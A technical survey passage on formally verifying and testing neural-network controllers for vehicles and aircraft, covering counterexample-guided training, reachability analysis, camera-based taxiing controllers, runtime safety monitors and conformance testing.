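When the search finds a failing run, engineers can repair the controller in an automated loop. They search for states where the network violates a condition, add those states to the training data, retrain, and search again. When the search finds no more such states, they attempt the proof. If the proof attempt produces a counterexample, they add that to the training data too. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

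A small example shows the rounds. The plant and controller are

next x = x + 0.1x³ + u,  u = −kx,

where k stands in for the thousands of weights in a real network. The requirement is that every step shrinks x by at least a tenth, for all x from −3 to 3. Each step multiplies x by 1 − k + 0.1x², so this factor must lie between −0.9 and 0.9. In each round, training picks the smallest k that works on its data and adds 0.1 to be safe.

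| Round | Largest x in the training data | k | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | x = 2, which moves to 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | x = 3, which moves to 3.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 | none |

In the third round the factor is −0.1 + 0.1x². Since x² lies between 0 and 9, the factor provably lies between −0.1 and 0.8 for every permitted x. This bound also makes x² a Lyapunov function, so x approaches zero from any start in the range.

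The cruise-control network that Teuber and colleagues retrained on NCubeV's counterexamples went through one round of this kind.

The final proof matters more here than for a controller that engineers train only once. After several rounds, the network has trained on the states where it used to fail, so its success on them is no longer evidence about how it behaves in other states. A proof covers every state in the box, however the network was trained.

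With a real network, the loop can fail in ways the example doesn't show. Changing the weights to correct the network at one state may break it at another. Li and colleagues add that the method typically needs a specially designed starting point for training, and that the finished network may still be hard to verify. Training corrects the network only at individual states, so it can produce a network that meets the condition everywhere but whose computed bounds are too loose to prove it.

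Li and colleagues describe certified training as a remedy. The trainer divides the range of states into pieces, and the verifier computes a bound on the worst violation in each piece. If the bound allows a violation, the trainer penalizes the network by that amount. The verifier computes the bounds with ordinary multiplications and additions, so the trainer can calculate how each weight affects the penalty and adjust the weights to reduce it. If a piece's penalty persists, the trainer splits that piece in two.

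In the example with k = 0.6, the factor lies between 0.8 and 1.3 on the piece from 2 to 3. The penalty is 0.4, because the worst value, 1.3, exceeds 0.9 by that amount. Raising k by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.1, so it disappears at k = 1.0. No other piece has a penalty, so the bounds then prove the condition. Counterexample-guided training would have needed to find a failing state first. The two methods also combine well, because a search for counterexamples works better inside a small piece than across the whole range.

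Li and colleagues (2026) trained controllers together with their Lyapunov functions for a model of a drone that flies in a vertical plane. The verifier checked the controller and Lyapunov function from certified training five times faster than those from counterexample-guided training. A verified Lyapunov function guarantees that the drone settles from every starting state in a certain region, but the condition doesn't apply outside that region. A smaller region is therefore easier to verify, so verification times are most comparable when the regions are similar in size. The fivefold figure also comes from a single system, the drone model.

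### Training on sets of states

The navigation benchmark is meant to show how training affects verification. Both of its networks were trained with reinforcement learning. The standard network was trained on one state at a time. For the robust network, the training algorithm replaced each state with a small set of possible states, passed the whole set through the network, and used all of it to update the weights.

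CORA's proof took 412 s for the standard network and 2.3 s for the robust one, a factor of about 180. For the standard network, CORA had to keep splitting the start box. CROWN-Reach's time fell by a smaller factor, from 135 s to 22 s, and it needed 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the robust network.

A likely reason is that a network trained on sets gives similar commands to neighbouring states, which keeps the computed sets small. Small differences in growth compound over a run. A set that gets 5% wider in each control period is 4.3 times as wide after the robot's thirty periods, while one that gets 2% narrower ends at about half its original width.

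The benchmark contains only one network of each kind, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training. Both networks meet the specification, but the published results don't otherwise compare how well they drive. That comparison matters because a controller that reacts gently to small differences may be easy to verify but slow to correct a real error.

Robustness training does not always help a verifier. For example, it left the bounds on Bukhari and colleagues' track-following network as loose as before. Still, the set-trained navigation network was easier for three tools to verify, and training happens once, whereas an engineer may have to repeat the proof after every change to the start box or the plant. It therefore makes sense for a team that intends to verify its controller to choose the training method with the verifier in mind.

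### Reachable sets that direct a search

In the procedures so far, simulation comes first and proof second. RampoNN reverses the order, using reachable sets to decide where to search in simulation. Tsujio and colleagues built it to check controllers that are conventional programs with branches rather than neural networks. It uses one neural network to model the plant and another to compute the robustness value.

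One of their test cases is a program that fills and drains a water tank, whose level must stay at or below 8 for 30 s. The program has four paths, depending on the level. RampoNN works as follows:

1. For each path, a solver finds the smallest and largest command the path can produce. When the level is between 5 and 7, for example, the program opens the inlet at a rate of (7 − level)/2, so this path can command any rate from 0 to 1.
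2. RampoNN arranges the possible sequences of paths in a tree, with one branch per path at every control cycle. Ten cycles of the tank program give about a million sequences.
3. For the start of a sequence, it computes a set containing all the plant's possible states from then on. From this set it computes a lower and an upper bound on the robustness value.
4. If the lower bound is positive, every continuation is safe and RampoNN discards that part of the tree. If the upper bound is negative, every continuation fails. If zero lies in between, RampoNN extends the sequence by one more cycle and repeats the calculation.
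5. A conventional falsification tool, S-TaLiRo, searches the full-length sequences that are still uncertain.

Suppose the tank's level is at most 5.5 with two cycles left, and no command can raise it by more than 1 per cycle. The level then never exceeds 7.5, so the robustness value is at least 0.5. RampoNN can drop all sixteen continuations without simulating them.

This works only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs in both networks with polynomials in Bernstein form, which always lie between their smallest and largest coefficients. They compared the two kinds of plant network on their second test case, a car engine, by dividing the volume of each computed box by that of a box around sampled outputs. For networks with three layers of 256 units, the ratio was 2.4 with Bernstein polynomials and 3.9 with ReLUs. With five layers of 2,048 units, it was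 20 against about 18,700. (The text of the study puts the Bernstein excess in the larger case at 19%, but the volumes in its own table give 1,901%.)

They then tested sequences of two to ten cycles, with a limit of three hours per run. S-TaLiRo on its own and a version of RampoNN with ReLU networks both ran out of time without finding the failures deep in the tree. The ReLU version's loose bounds left almost every sequence uncertain. The group's earlier tool, which searches the tree without these networks, covered all of it but found fewer failures. RampoNN found the most, and only RampoNN found the deepest ones in the engine. Tsujio and colleagues report an acceleration of up to 98.27%. If this figure is the reduction in running time, the search was up to 58 times faster.

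They also used RampoNN to debug the engine's throttle program. The program must keep the car below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 rpm. The first version used a single formula, and RampoNN found a failure in 40 s. The second version added a branch that eases off the throttle above 80 mph. At 100 mph and 4,300 rpm, it sets the throttle to about 64 instead of 75. This removed the first fault but introduced another at the switch between the branches. After about a minute, RampoNN found a failure in which the program follows the old branch for five cycles and the new one for five. The third version has four branches, and after 17 minutes RampoNN had found no failure in it.

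That last result rests partly on proof and partly on search. The discarded sequences are proved safe, provided the plant network's error stays within a bound that RampoNN takes as given. If an engineer estimates this bound from sample runs, the error could be larger elsewhere, and a discarded sequence could then be unsafe. For the uncertain sequences, the only evidence of safety is that S-TaLiRo found no violations, and Tsujio and colleagues acknowledge that such a search can miss them.

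A verifier for neural-network controllers could direct a search in the same way, because an unfinished proof leaves a list of undecided pieces. Suppose the verifier proves 99% of the start box safe, and an engineer then simulates 3,000 random starts from the remaining 1% without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the engineer can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of that remainder fails, which is less than one in 100,000 of the whole box. If the same 3,000 runs were spread over the whole box, they would only support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

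The calculation assumes that the proof and the simulator describe the same loop, and that real starting states are spread evenly over the box. The proof lowers the bound substantially only when it covers most of the box. CORA's proof for CartPole covers 2.6% of it, so restricting 3,000 successful runs to the rest would lower the bound from 0.100% to 0.097%.

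## Controllers that steer by camera images

A closed-loop proof needs an equation for the network's input. Geometry supplied one for the racing car's lidar, but none exists for a camera in a real scene. A camera on an aircraft 3 m left of a runway's centreline can record countless different images, depending on the sun, the clouds, the worn paint and the tyre marks. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 m ahead, a set of images that nobody can define mathematically.

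Covering every possible image would not work either. Even at 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Nearly all look like static, and a network trained on runway images could output almost anything for them.

Much of the research uses one task, in which a simulated Cessna taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a network estimates the aircraft's offset p from the centreline and its heading θ relative to it. A simple formula then turns the estimates, p̂ and θ̂, into a steering angle φ. In several of the studies, the loop is

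p′ = 5 sin θ,  θ′ = tan φ,  φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂,

where the last formula takes metres and degrees. If the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline, points straight ahead and estimates both correctly, φ is 3.7° and the aircraft turns back at about 3.7° per second. It leaves the runway when p exceeds 10 m on either side. The studies use several different networks, so a proof about one does not cover the others.

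### Failures in simulated weather

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, in the flight simulator X-Plane. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that draws test cases from a Scenic program, runs them and records the robustness values. Boeing did not tell the testers which images it had trained the network on, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

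The tests varied six parameters: the aircraft's offset (up to 8 m), its distance along the runway (up to 2,000 m), its heading (up to 30° off), the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many tests started further out, the testers gave the aircraft 10 s to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30 s run.

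The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. These rates don't apply to ordinary taxiing, which seldom begins 8 m off the centreline at an angle of 30°. But a controller should have handled these starts, since each left enough time to reach the centreline.

Plotting the robustness value against each quantity revealed several causes of poor performance. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings, the aircraft veered off completely. In the afternoon, the network did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When the testers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

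The team also repeated the failing runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of them passed, so the steering formula was not at fault. The team then retrained the network on the same number of images as Boeing had used, but took them from the test program.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random samples | 82% | 3.9% |
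| Retrained on evenly spread samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but even the last network usually strays several metres at the intersection, and it does worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Training the 82% network further with added intersection images lowered its score to 73%, while adding the same number of general images raised it to 85%. All these scores come from the conditions that supplied the new training images, so they are weak evidence of how the networks would perform in, say, snow or at night.

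### A verifier that chooses the disturbance

Adaptive stress testing can search for rare sequences of misleading images that tests in random weather may miss. Julian and colleagues used the network verifier Marabou to reduce each disturbance of an 8 × 16 image from 128 numbers to one.

At each second of the run, the search picks only a direction, left or right, and a limit δ on how much any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change. Marabou then checks whether any change within δ can move the rudder command by more than ε. It returns either a disturbed image that does this or a proof that none exists. The program checks ten values of ε at once and narrows the range to find a disturbance within δ that is nearly the most damaging possible.

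In 400 ordinary simulations under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than 1.015 m from the centreline after 20 s. When the aircraft started near the centre, the search found no failure with disturbances of up to 0.027 per pixel. At 0.028, it found disturbances that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 0.04 in 11 steps. At 0.035, pushing steadily to one side was not enough, so the disturbances it found turned the aircraft right and then sharply left.

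Random disturbances were far weaker. Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random patterns at each step, also limited to 0.035, and kept the most damaging one, but the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centreline.

The search rates a disturbance's likelihood only by its largest pixel change, so a pattern constructed with Marabou gets the same rating as random noise of the same size. The failing sequences are therefore poor evidence of how often the aircraft would leave a real taxiway.

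In the failures, the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. When Julian and colleagues replayed the attack from other points along the taxiway, it succeeded only if the aircraft crossed in a gap.

### Generated images in place of the camera

To get a proof, Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). This generator produces an 8 × 16 image from four numbers: the offset, the heading and two latent variables that stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash or a gap is in view. They joined it to the taxiing network from the stress-testing study to form a single network that turns the four numbers into a steering command, which existing verifiers can handle.

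The generator was trained on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, covering a 200 m stretch of runway. A second network was trained to distinguish generated images from simulator images, and the generator was trained to produce images that the second network would misclassify. The trained generator was too complex for the verifier, so a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, was trained to reproduce its output.

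The proof divides offset and heading into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering commands over all states in the cell and all permitted values of the latent variables. The plant's equations then give every cell that the aircraft could enter next. The latent variables may change arbitrarily from one step to the next, so the proof also covers sequences of images that no real runway would produce.

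Katz and colleagues proved two results:

- From any offset on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small, the aircraft never leaves the runway. The verdict is unknown for starts near an edge that point outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn.
- From any start within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of its direction, the aircraft is in a small region around the centre after 16 s and stays there. The computed set stops changing at that point, which makes it an invariant, so the result has no time limit.

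The second result doesn't imply the first, because an aircraft that starts on the runway's edge, pointing 10° outwards, rolls off before it turns back.

They also simulated the aircraft from nine offsets, once with X-Plane's images and once with generated ones. The paths looked similar, and all stayed on the runway and ended near the centre. This suggests that the generated images can stand in for X-Plane's on average, but nine pairs of runs cannot show that the generator produces every image the camera might capture.

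The method's bounds were also loose. Cai and colleagues joined the plant to the two networks and analysed several control periods as one large network, which preserves the link between state and command. The earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs, so the aircraft stays closer to the centre than the first proof showed. Ladner and colleagues list the joined network among the benchmarks of the 2026 verification competition.

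### When the generator omits a real image

If the camera delivers an image that the generator cannot produce for that offset and heading, the proof sets no limit on the next steering command. If the aircraft is still in a proved cell after that command, the guarantee resumes from there. Otherwise, the proof no longer covers it.

The proof certainly doesn't cover every image the camera could take. The training images came from one 200 m stretch, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Shadows and runway intersections, both of which made TaxiNet fail, would lie outside the proof unless the generator happened to produce something equivalent. Katz and colleagues also restricted both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This restriction excluded 36% of the latent values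 from the proof.

To measure the omissions, they used the verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. They defined distance as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. They found that one candidate generator drew only the gaps between dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered any image with a dash in view.

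However, a small distance between real and generated images is less reassuring than it seems. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 gives a distance of 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. In the stress tests, disturbances no larger than this drove the aircraft off the taxiway when the search applied them at every step. A generator could therefore match every real image to within a distance of about 0.32 and still omit images that affect whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

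Newer generators reproduce camera images more closely. The generator in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) had a typical pixel error of 0.032 on taxiing images withheld from training, against 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' generator of the same size. Its latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof.

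Akinwande and colleagues' proofs concern a car that must brake before an obstacle. Using an older generator of grey images, Cai and colleagues had left 38% of 10,000 cells undecided. With the same generator, the new procedure decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding failing runs in the other 3,464. But that generator reproduces the scene's average brightness and loses its structure, so these results apply to images that barely resemble a road. With the more faithful generator, for colour images, the procedure has proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825 are undecided, nearly all because the team has not yet analysed them. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a camera, and that they trained and tested theirs on simulated images.

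### Mapping the images that lead off the runway

Another approach uses the simulator's own images but gives up the guarantee. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over offset, heading and distance along a 150 m stretch of runway. At each point they rendered the camera's image once, ran the network on it and stored the steering command. With the stored commands, the closed loop depends only on the state, so they could work backwards from the runway's edges to compute which states lead off the runway. Engineers can then inspect the images from those states.

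For comparison, they repeated the calculation with perfect estimates. Some starting states still lead off the runway because the aircraft points outwards too close to the edge. The network's estimation errors cause the additional unsafe states found in the original calculation. More of these are on the right of the centreline, where the wing-mounted camera captures less of the runway.

In one patch of unsafe states, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at 9 pm, because the marking was too dark to see. Further along the runway, however, the centreline itself was too dim at night, and the aircraft left the runway from a start that was safe in the morning.

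The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a full run from every grid point would take an estimated 67.5 days. Most of the saving comes from rendering the image at each grid point once, rather than in every run that passes through that point. The advantage is much smaller for finding a single failure. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to hit the misleading marking, which takes under 15 minutes at 6 s a run. The map is more useful for showing how far each unsafe region extends and how it changes between morning and night.

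The map is approximate because a failure may lie between grid points, and each map applies to only one time of day. Covering 101 times of day would take about 27 days if each map took as long to compute, and adding cloud and rain would multiply that time further.

### Proving safety for every error within a bound

A proof can also leave out the images. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the network's estimate as the true value plus an error, and prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for every sequence of errors within a bound.

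The steering formula shows how much error the aircraft can tolerate. If the network's errors are constant, the aircraft settles where the formula gives a steering angle of zero. One degree of heading error has the same effect as 0.44/0.74, or about 0.59 m, of offset error. If the network's offset is wrong by 4 m and its heading by 5° in the same direction, the aircraft ends up 4 + 5 × 0.59 = 7.0 m from the centreline, which is still on the runway. Errors that vary can push it a little further.

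For each state on a grid, Lin and colleagues calculate the smallest margin to the runway's edge that any permitted errors could cause within 20 s, working backwards from the end of the run. The worst error at each moment is at one end of its range, so the calculation needs to try only the extremes. It takes at most 2 s on a graphics processor.

The bound comes from the network's errors on a set of X-Plane test images. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, the proof succeeds with a bound that contains 99.68% of the observed errors. With a bound that contains 99.7%, the original steering formula fails, though other choices of its two constants remain safe.

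The remaining 0.32% are the largest errors, and the proof excludes them. If the camera takes one image a second and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 images produces an error above the bound is 1 − 0.9968²⁰, or about 6%. The aircraft would usually survive one such error, because the proof allows for the largest permitted error at every moment. But large errors tend to occur together. Chakraborty and Bansal found them concentrated where they are most dangerous, near the runway's edges with the aircraft pointing away from the centre.

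Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can bound the errors of a whole run. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs. Under the same conditions, the largest error in a new run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 1%. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies this idea separately to different regions of the state space, on another control task, so the bound can be tighter where the network is more accurate. A total risk of 5% over five regions allows 1% for each.

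### Error bounds in new light

The ranking argument depends on new runs coming from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so it fails when conditions change, for example from noon to dusk. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calibrates a taxiing network for a small simulated robot on images from the same collection as its training images. The statistics therefore do not support applying that calibration to a taxiway that looks different.

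TaxiNet's accuracy can change greatly with lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) sorts headings into a few classes and reports that the network picks the right class for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The paper does not test a conformal bound, but treating the predicted class as one would give an error rate of about 9% in bright light and 46% in the dark, so a bound calibrated in daylight would badly understate the error rate at night.

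Their remedy is to measure the errors separately for each condition. For every true state, a table records how often the network reports each possible estimate. Combined with the steering and the plant, the table gives the probability of moving from each state to the next, and so of leaving the permitted area. The calculation then combines stretches of bright and dark taxiing, even if their order is not known in advance. Suppose a bright stretch fails with a probability of at most 1% and a dark one with at most 5%, and every successful stretch ends in a state from which those limits hold again. Three bright stretches and two dark ones, in any order, then fail with a total probability of at most 13%.

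An expert has to list the conditions and collect images for each, so any condition the expert doesn't think of, such as snow, is not covered. The calculation also treats the error on each image as a new random draw that depends only on the current state. As with the zeppelin's gusts, this can understate how likely long runs of errors are, because a shadow that causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next.

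## Checking the proof's assumptions while the vehicle is moving

A vehicle with a correct proof can still meet conditions that the proof did not assume, but it can check some of the assumptions itself as it drives. In each control period, it goes through these steps:

1. The network reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers that command in that state.
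3. If not, a fallback controller supplies a command that the proof does cover.
4. The vehicle carries out the command.
5. At the next reading, the model monitor compares the new state with the previous one and checks whether the proof's equations allow that movement. If they don't, the fallback takes over.

Engineers call this pairing of an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback the Simplex architecture. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) added two monitors derived from the safety proof. One checks that the command is permitted, and the other checks that the vehicle moves as the equations allow. If both conditions hold and the vehicle starts a period inside the proof's invariant, it also ends the period inside the invariant, so the monitors extend the guarantee one period at a time.

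The car on a line, which must keep its position p positive, illustrates both monitors. Its controller monitor requires p + Tv > 0, with T = 1 s. At p = 3 m, the network outputs a velocity of −2 m/s. Since 3 − 2 = 1 is positive, the controller monitor accepts the command. A second later the car is at p = 1 m, as the equations predict, so the model monitor's check also passes. The network then outputs −2 m/s again. Since 1 − 2 = −1 is negative, the controller monitor rejects the command and the fallback sets v = 0, which keeps the car at p = 1 m.

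Suppose instead that the first command had taken the car to 0.6, because the road slopes downhill. The car is still at a safe position and its command was a permitted one, but the model monitor fails, since a car moving at −2 cannot get from 3 to 0.6 in one second. A simpler monitor that only checked whether p is positive would stay silent until the car had crossed zero. (In practice the model monitor needs some slack, because no measurement matches a prediction exactly.)

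### The fallback or the next-best command

A fallback ignores the probabilities the network assigns to actions, whereas the shield in the highway study chose the most probable action that the monitor accepted. If a network gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1, and the monitor rejects accelerating, a braking fallback brakes, while a shield holds speed, provided the monitor accepts that.

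The car on a line has no ranking of commands, because its network outputs a single velocity. An engineer could define the next-best command as the permitted velocity closest to that output. If the car is at p = 1 and the network outputs −2, the next-best command might be −0.9, which would take the car to 0.1. The fallback would leave it at 1. The theorem covers both choices, but at 0.1 the car has far less room for error if the equations are slightly wrong.

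### Waypoint following in AirSim

Bohrer and colleagues derived monitors from their waypoint proof and tested them in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics they had not written. The proof models a car that follows straight lines and circular arcs, and it allows the car to stray from the ideal path within a set tolerance. They set the tolerance to 1 m, and the fallback was to brake as hard as possible.

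None of the controllers in the study was a neural network. The bang-bang controller switches between steering hard left and hard right. The three proportional-derivative (PD) controllers, tuned for different speeds, make corrections that grow with the error in position and heading. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The courses were Rect, with medium turns; Turns, with tight turns at low speed; and Clover, with wide curves at nearly 30 m/s. The table shows how often each monitor's check failed, with the controller monitor first and the model monitor second.

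| Driver | Rect | Turns | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 0.5%; 36.8% | 1.0%; 18.6% | did not finish |
| PD 1 (slowest) | 0.1%; 8.2% | 1.0%; 4.0% | 0.2%; 66% |
| PD 2 | 0.1%; 8.5% | 1.1%; 6.8% | 0.2%; 66% |
| PD 3 (fastest) | 0.2%; 14% | 4.7%; 11% | 0.2%; 66% |
| Human | 1.1%; 41.3% | 3.6%; 21.1% | 0.3%; 48% |

The controllers seldom chose a command that the proof did not cover, but the simulated car far more often moved in a way that the proof's equations did not allow. The assumptions about motion held in 96% of checks for the slowest PD controller on Turns, but in only 34% on Clover. The proof could not have supplied these percentages, because the theorem is valid however often its assumptions hold. Simulation measured them, but only for AirSim's car. A real car may satisfy the assumptions less often, partly because AirSim does not explicitly simulate sensing error.

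Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is true of the PD controllers on the first two courses but not on Clover, where the absence of violations is mainly ordinary simulation evidence. (The PD controllers averaged 29.5 m/s there, which is hard to reconcile with full braking after two thirds of the checks.)

The study describes safety as following the path within the tolerance and obeying the speed limits, but the theorem's final condition is narrower. It requires the car's speed to be within a waypoint's limits only when the car is within the tolerance of that waypoint, so a car that misses the waypoint by 5 m does not violate the condition, whatever its speed.

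### When the monitor is too strict

A monitor that repeatedly triggers braking can stop a car from reaching its goal. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues encountered this problem in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) when they applied the controller monitor from the AirSim study to a neural network. The network had learned to steer a simulated racing car by imitating a conventional controller.

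On an L-shaped track, the network kept the car close to the centreline, but the monitor raised repeated alarms. Some came just after the car passed a waypoint and before it received the next one. Others came when the car was correcting a large deviation gently, so it was not yet pointing at the waypoint. The proof's model does not include wheel slip or counter-steering, so the monitor rejects some sensible driving. With this monitor alone, the fallback would often have intervened for small deviations.

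Lin and colleagues therefore added a second check. At each step, a reachability tool computes where the car could go in the near future and whether that area overlaps an obstacle or the edge of the track. The two checks together determine who drives:

| Zone | Short-range check | Waypoint monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | passes | passes | The network drives |
| Yellow | passes | fails | The network drives, and the program looks for a safe state to return to |
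| Red | fails | passes or fails | The fallback steers towards the last safe state found |

The L-shaped track produced no red alarms. On two other tracks, whose curves were missing from the training data, the car left the road when the network drove alone but stayed on it with the combined monitor and the fallback. It also avoided three moving obstacles in another test. There were only a handful of runs, so they don't establish a failure rate.

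The car no longer has its long-term guarantee in the yellow zone. For example, a car 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s passes a check that covers the next second, because it travels only 20 m in that time. But if it can brake at no more than 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable. The protection from the short-range check depends on how far ahead it covers and on what the fallback can still do at that point.

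The fallback here is a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans several commands ahead by solving an optimisation problem. It gets the car as close to the stored safe state as it can, but nobody has proved that it will always find a workable plan. The program also finds its safe states by sampling, which can miss them. Lin and colleagues leave both problems to future work. They also omit the model monitor, assuming that the tolerance covers any error in the model, but in AirSim this assumption failed more often than any other.

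### Violations noticed too late

The model monitor can only check a movement after it has happened. Suppose the car at p = 3 receives the command −2.9. The controller monitor accepts it, because 3 − 2.9 = 0.1. If the car actually moves at −3.2, it is at −0.2 by the next reading, and the alarm comes after the collision. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a fallback can preserve safety after a model violation, but only if it acts from the last state before the violation, which a real car has already left by the time the monitor detects the problem.

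ModelPlex includes a third monitor for this reason. The prediction monitor checks before each command whether the vehicle would stay safe even if its motion departed from the equations by the largest amount allowed. If the car's velocity can differ from the command by up to 0.3 m/s, the rule becomes

p + T(v − 0.3) > 0.

At p = 3, this rejects −2.9 and accepts −2.6.

The fallback also has to withstand this deviation. The command v = 0 was always safe in the original model, but it no longer is. The car may now roll backwards at 0.3 m/s, so from p = 0.2 it can reach −0.1 within one period. Commanding v = 0.3 would work, because the car then cannot move backwards. The fallback is therefore guaranteed to be safe only if the deviation has a known limit, as Mitsch and Platzer (2016) state; otherwise, switching to it is a best effort.

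### Monitors that see only measurements

The examples so far assume that the monitors have the car's exact position, but a real monitor has only an estimate. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m, a car measured at 3 m may really be at 2.8 m, and the accepted command of −2.9 could then take it past zero even if it carries out the command exactly. A safe controller must therefore choose a command that is safe for every true state consistent with the measurement. The model monitor, by contrast, raises an alarm only if no possible true states could explain the readings.

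A check that allows for measurement error can miss slow drift. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 study, an aircraft measures the speed of an intruder, which the proof assumes to be constant. If each reading can be off by 0.1, two readings of the same speed may differ by up to 0.2. Readings of 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74 therefore pass when each is compared only with the one before it, although the first and last differ by 0.24, which means the speed has risen.

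A monitor that retains information from earlier readings detects the drift. The first reading puts the true speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second and third raise the lower end to 0.56. The fourth requires a speed of at least 0.64, above the first reading's limit of 0.60, so no constant speed is consistent with all four. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor stores only the current range rather than a growing list of measurements.

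Sensor noise can still hide deviations. In simulations of a water tank with an imprecise level sensor, the monitor should have raised an alarm on about 6% of the steps it passed, and it raised false alarms on about 7% of the acceptable steps. The safety theorems also assume that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit. The racing car's lidar error exceeded a similar limit by several metres whenever a ray bounced off a shiny surface.

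### Conformance testing before deployment

The limit of 0.3 m/s has to come from measurements. In conformance testing, engineers record runs of the real machine, compare them with the model and widen the range of behavior the model allows until it includes every recorded run. If the car on a line sometimes moved 0.25 m/s faster than commanded in these tests, its model would need to allow a velocity error of at least 0.25 m/s.

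Safety proofs usually require reachset conformance, which means that at every moment the model's reachable set contains every output the real machine can produce. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that if the model's reachable sets then avoid the unsafe region, the machine does too. Not every reach property carries over this way. If each run may enter the goal at its own time, the model must meet a stricter requirement called trace conformance, under which it reproduces whole runs of the machine and not only its possible outputs at each moment.

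Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, automate the widening. Their method keeps the engineer's equations and adds ranges for disturbances, measurement noise and errors in the starting state. An optimiser then looks for the smallest ranges that explain all the recorded runs. If it adjusts d ranges to fit n runs, the probability that the widened model also covers a new run is, on average, at least

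1 − d/(n + 1).

For a simulated pendulum 5% longer than its model, d is 5, so with 500 runs the average coverage is at least 99%. A stricter calculation gives a coverage of at least 95%, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the 500 runs were misleading enough to make this false. Raising this bound to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

Each of these runs lasts half a second. If an hour of operation counts as 7,200 new runs, 95% coverage allows about 360 of them to fall outside the model. The bound also holds only if the test runs come from the same conditions as later use. Conformance testing makes the assumptions more realistic, but the vehicle still needs a model monitor to detect when they fail.

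Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested such limits on model ships in *Staying on Spec*, though without a neural-network controller or the term conformance testing. They sent a vessel across a laboratory pool about 100 times with random commands and used its motion to calculate the forces that their equations did not account for. They took the extremes of these forces as the limits for future disturbances, with separate limits for still water and waves. In 60 later trials with waves, the disturbance exceeded those limits twice.

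They used the limits to predict where another ship could be over the next 2.5 s, and an autonomous tugboat turned away when the predicted area indicated a possible encounter. The tugboat had no collisions in 40 encounters. A version that used only the centre of each predicted area had five collisions in 40, three of them in head-on encounters with waves.

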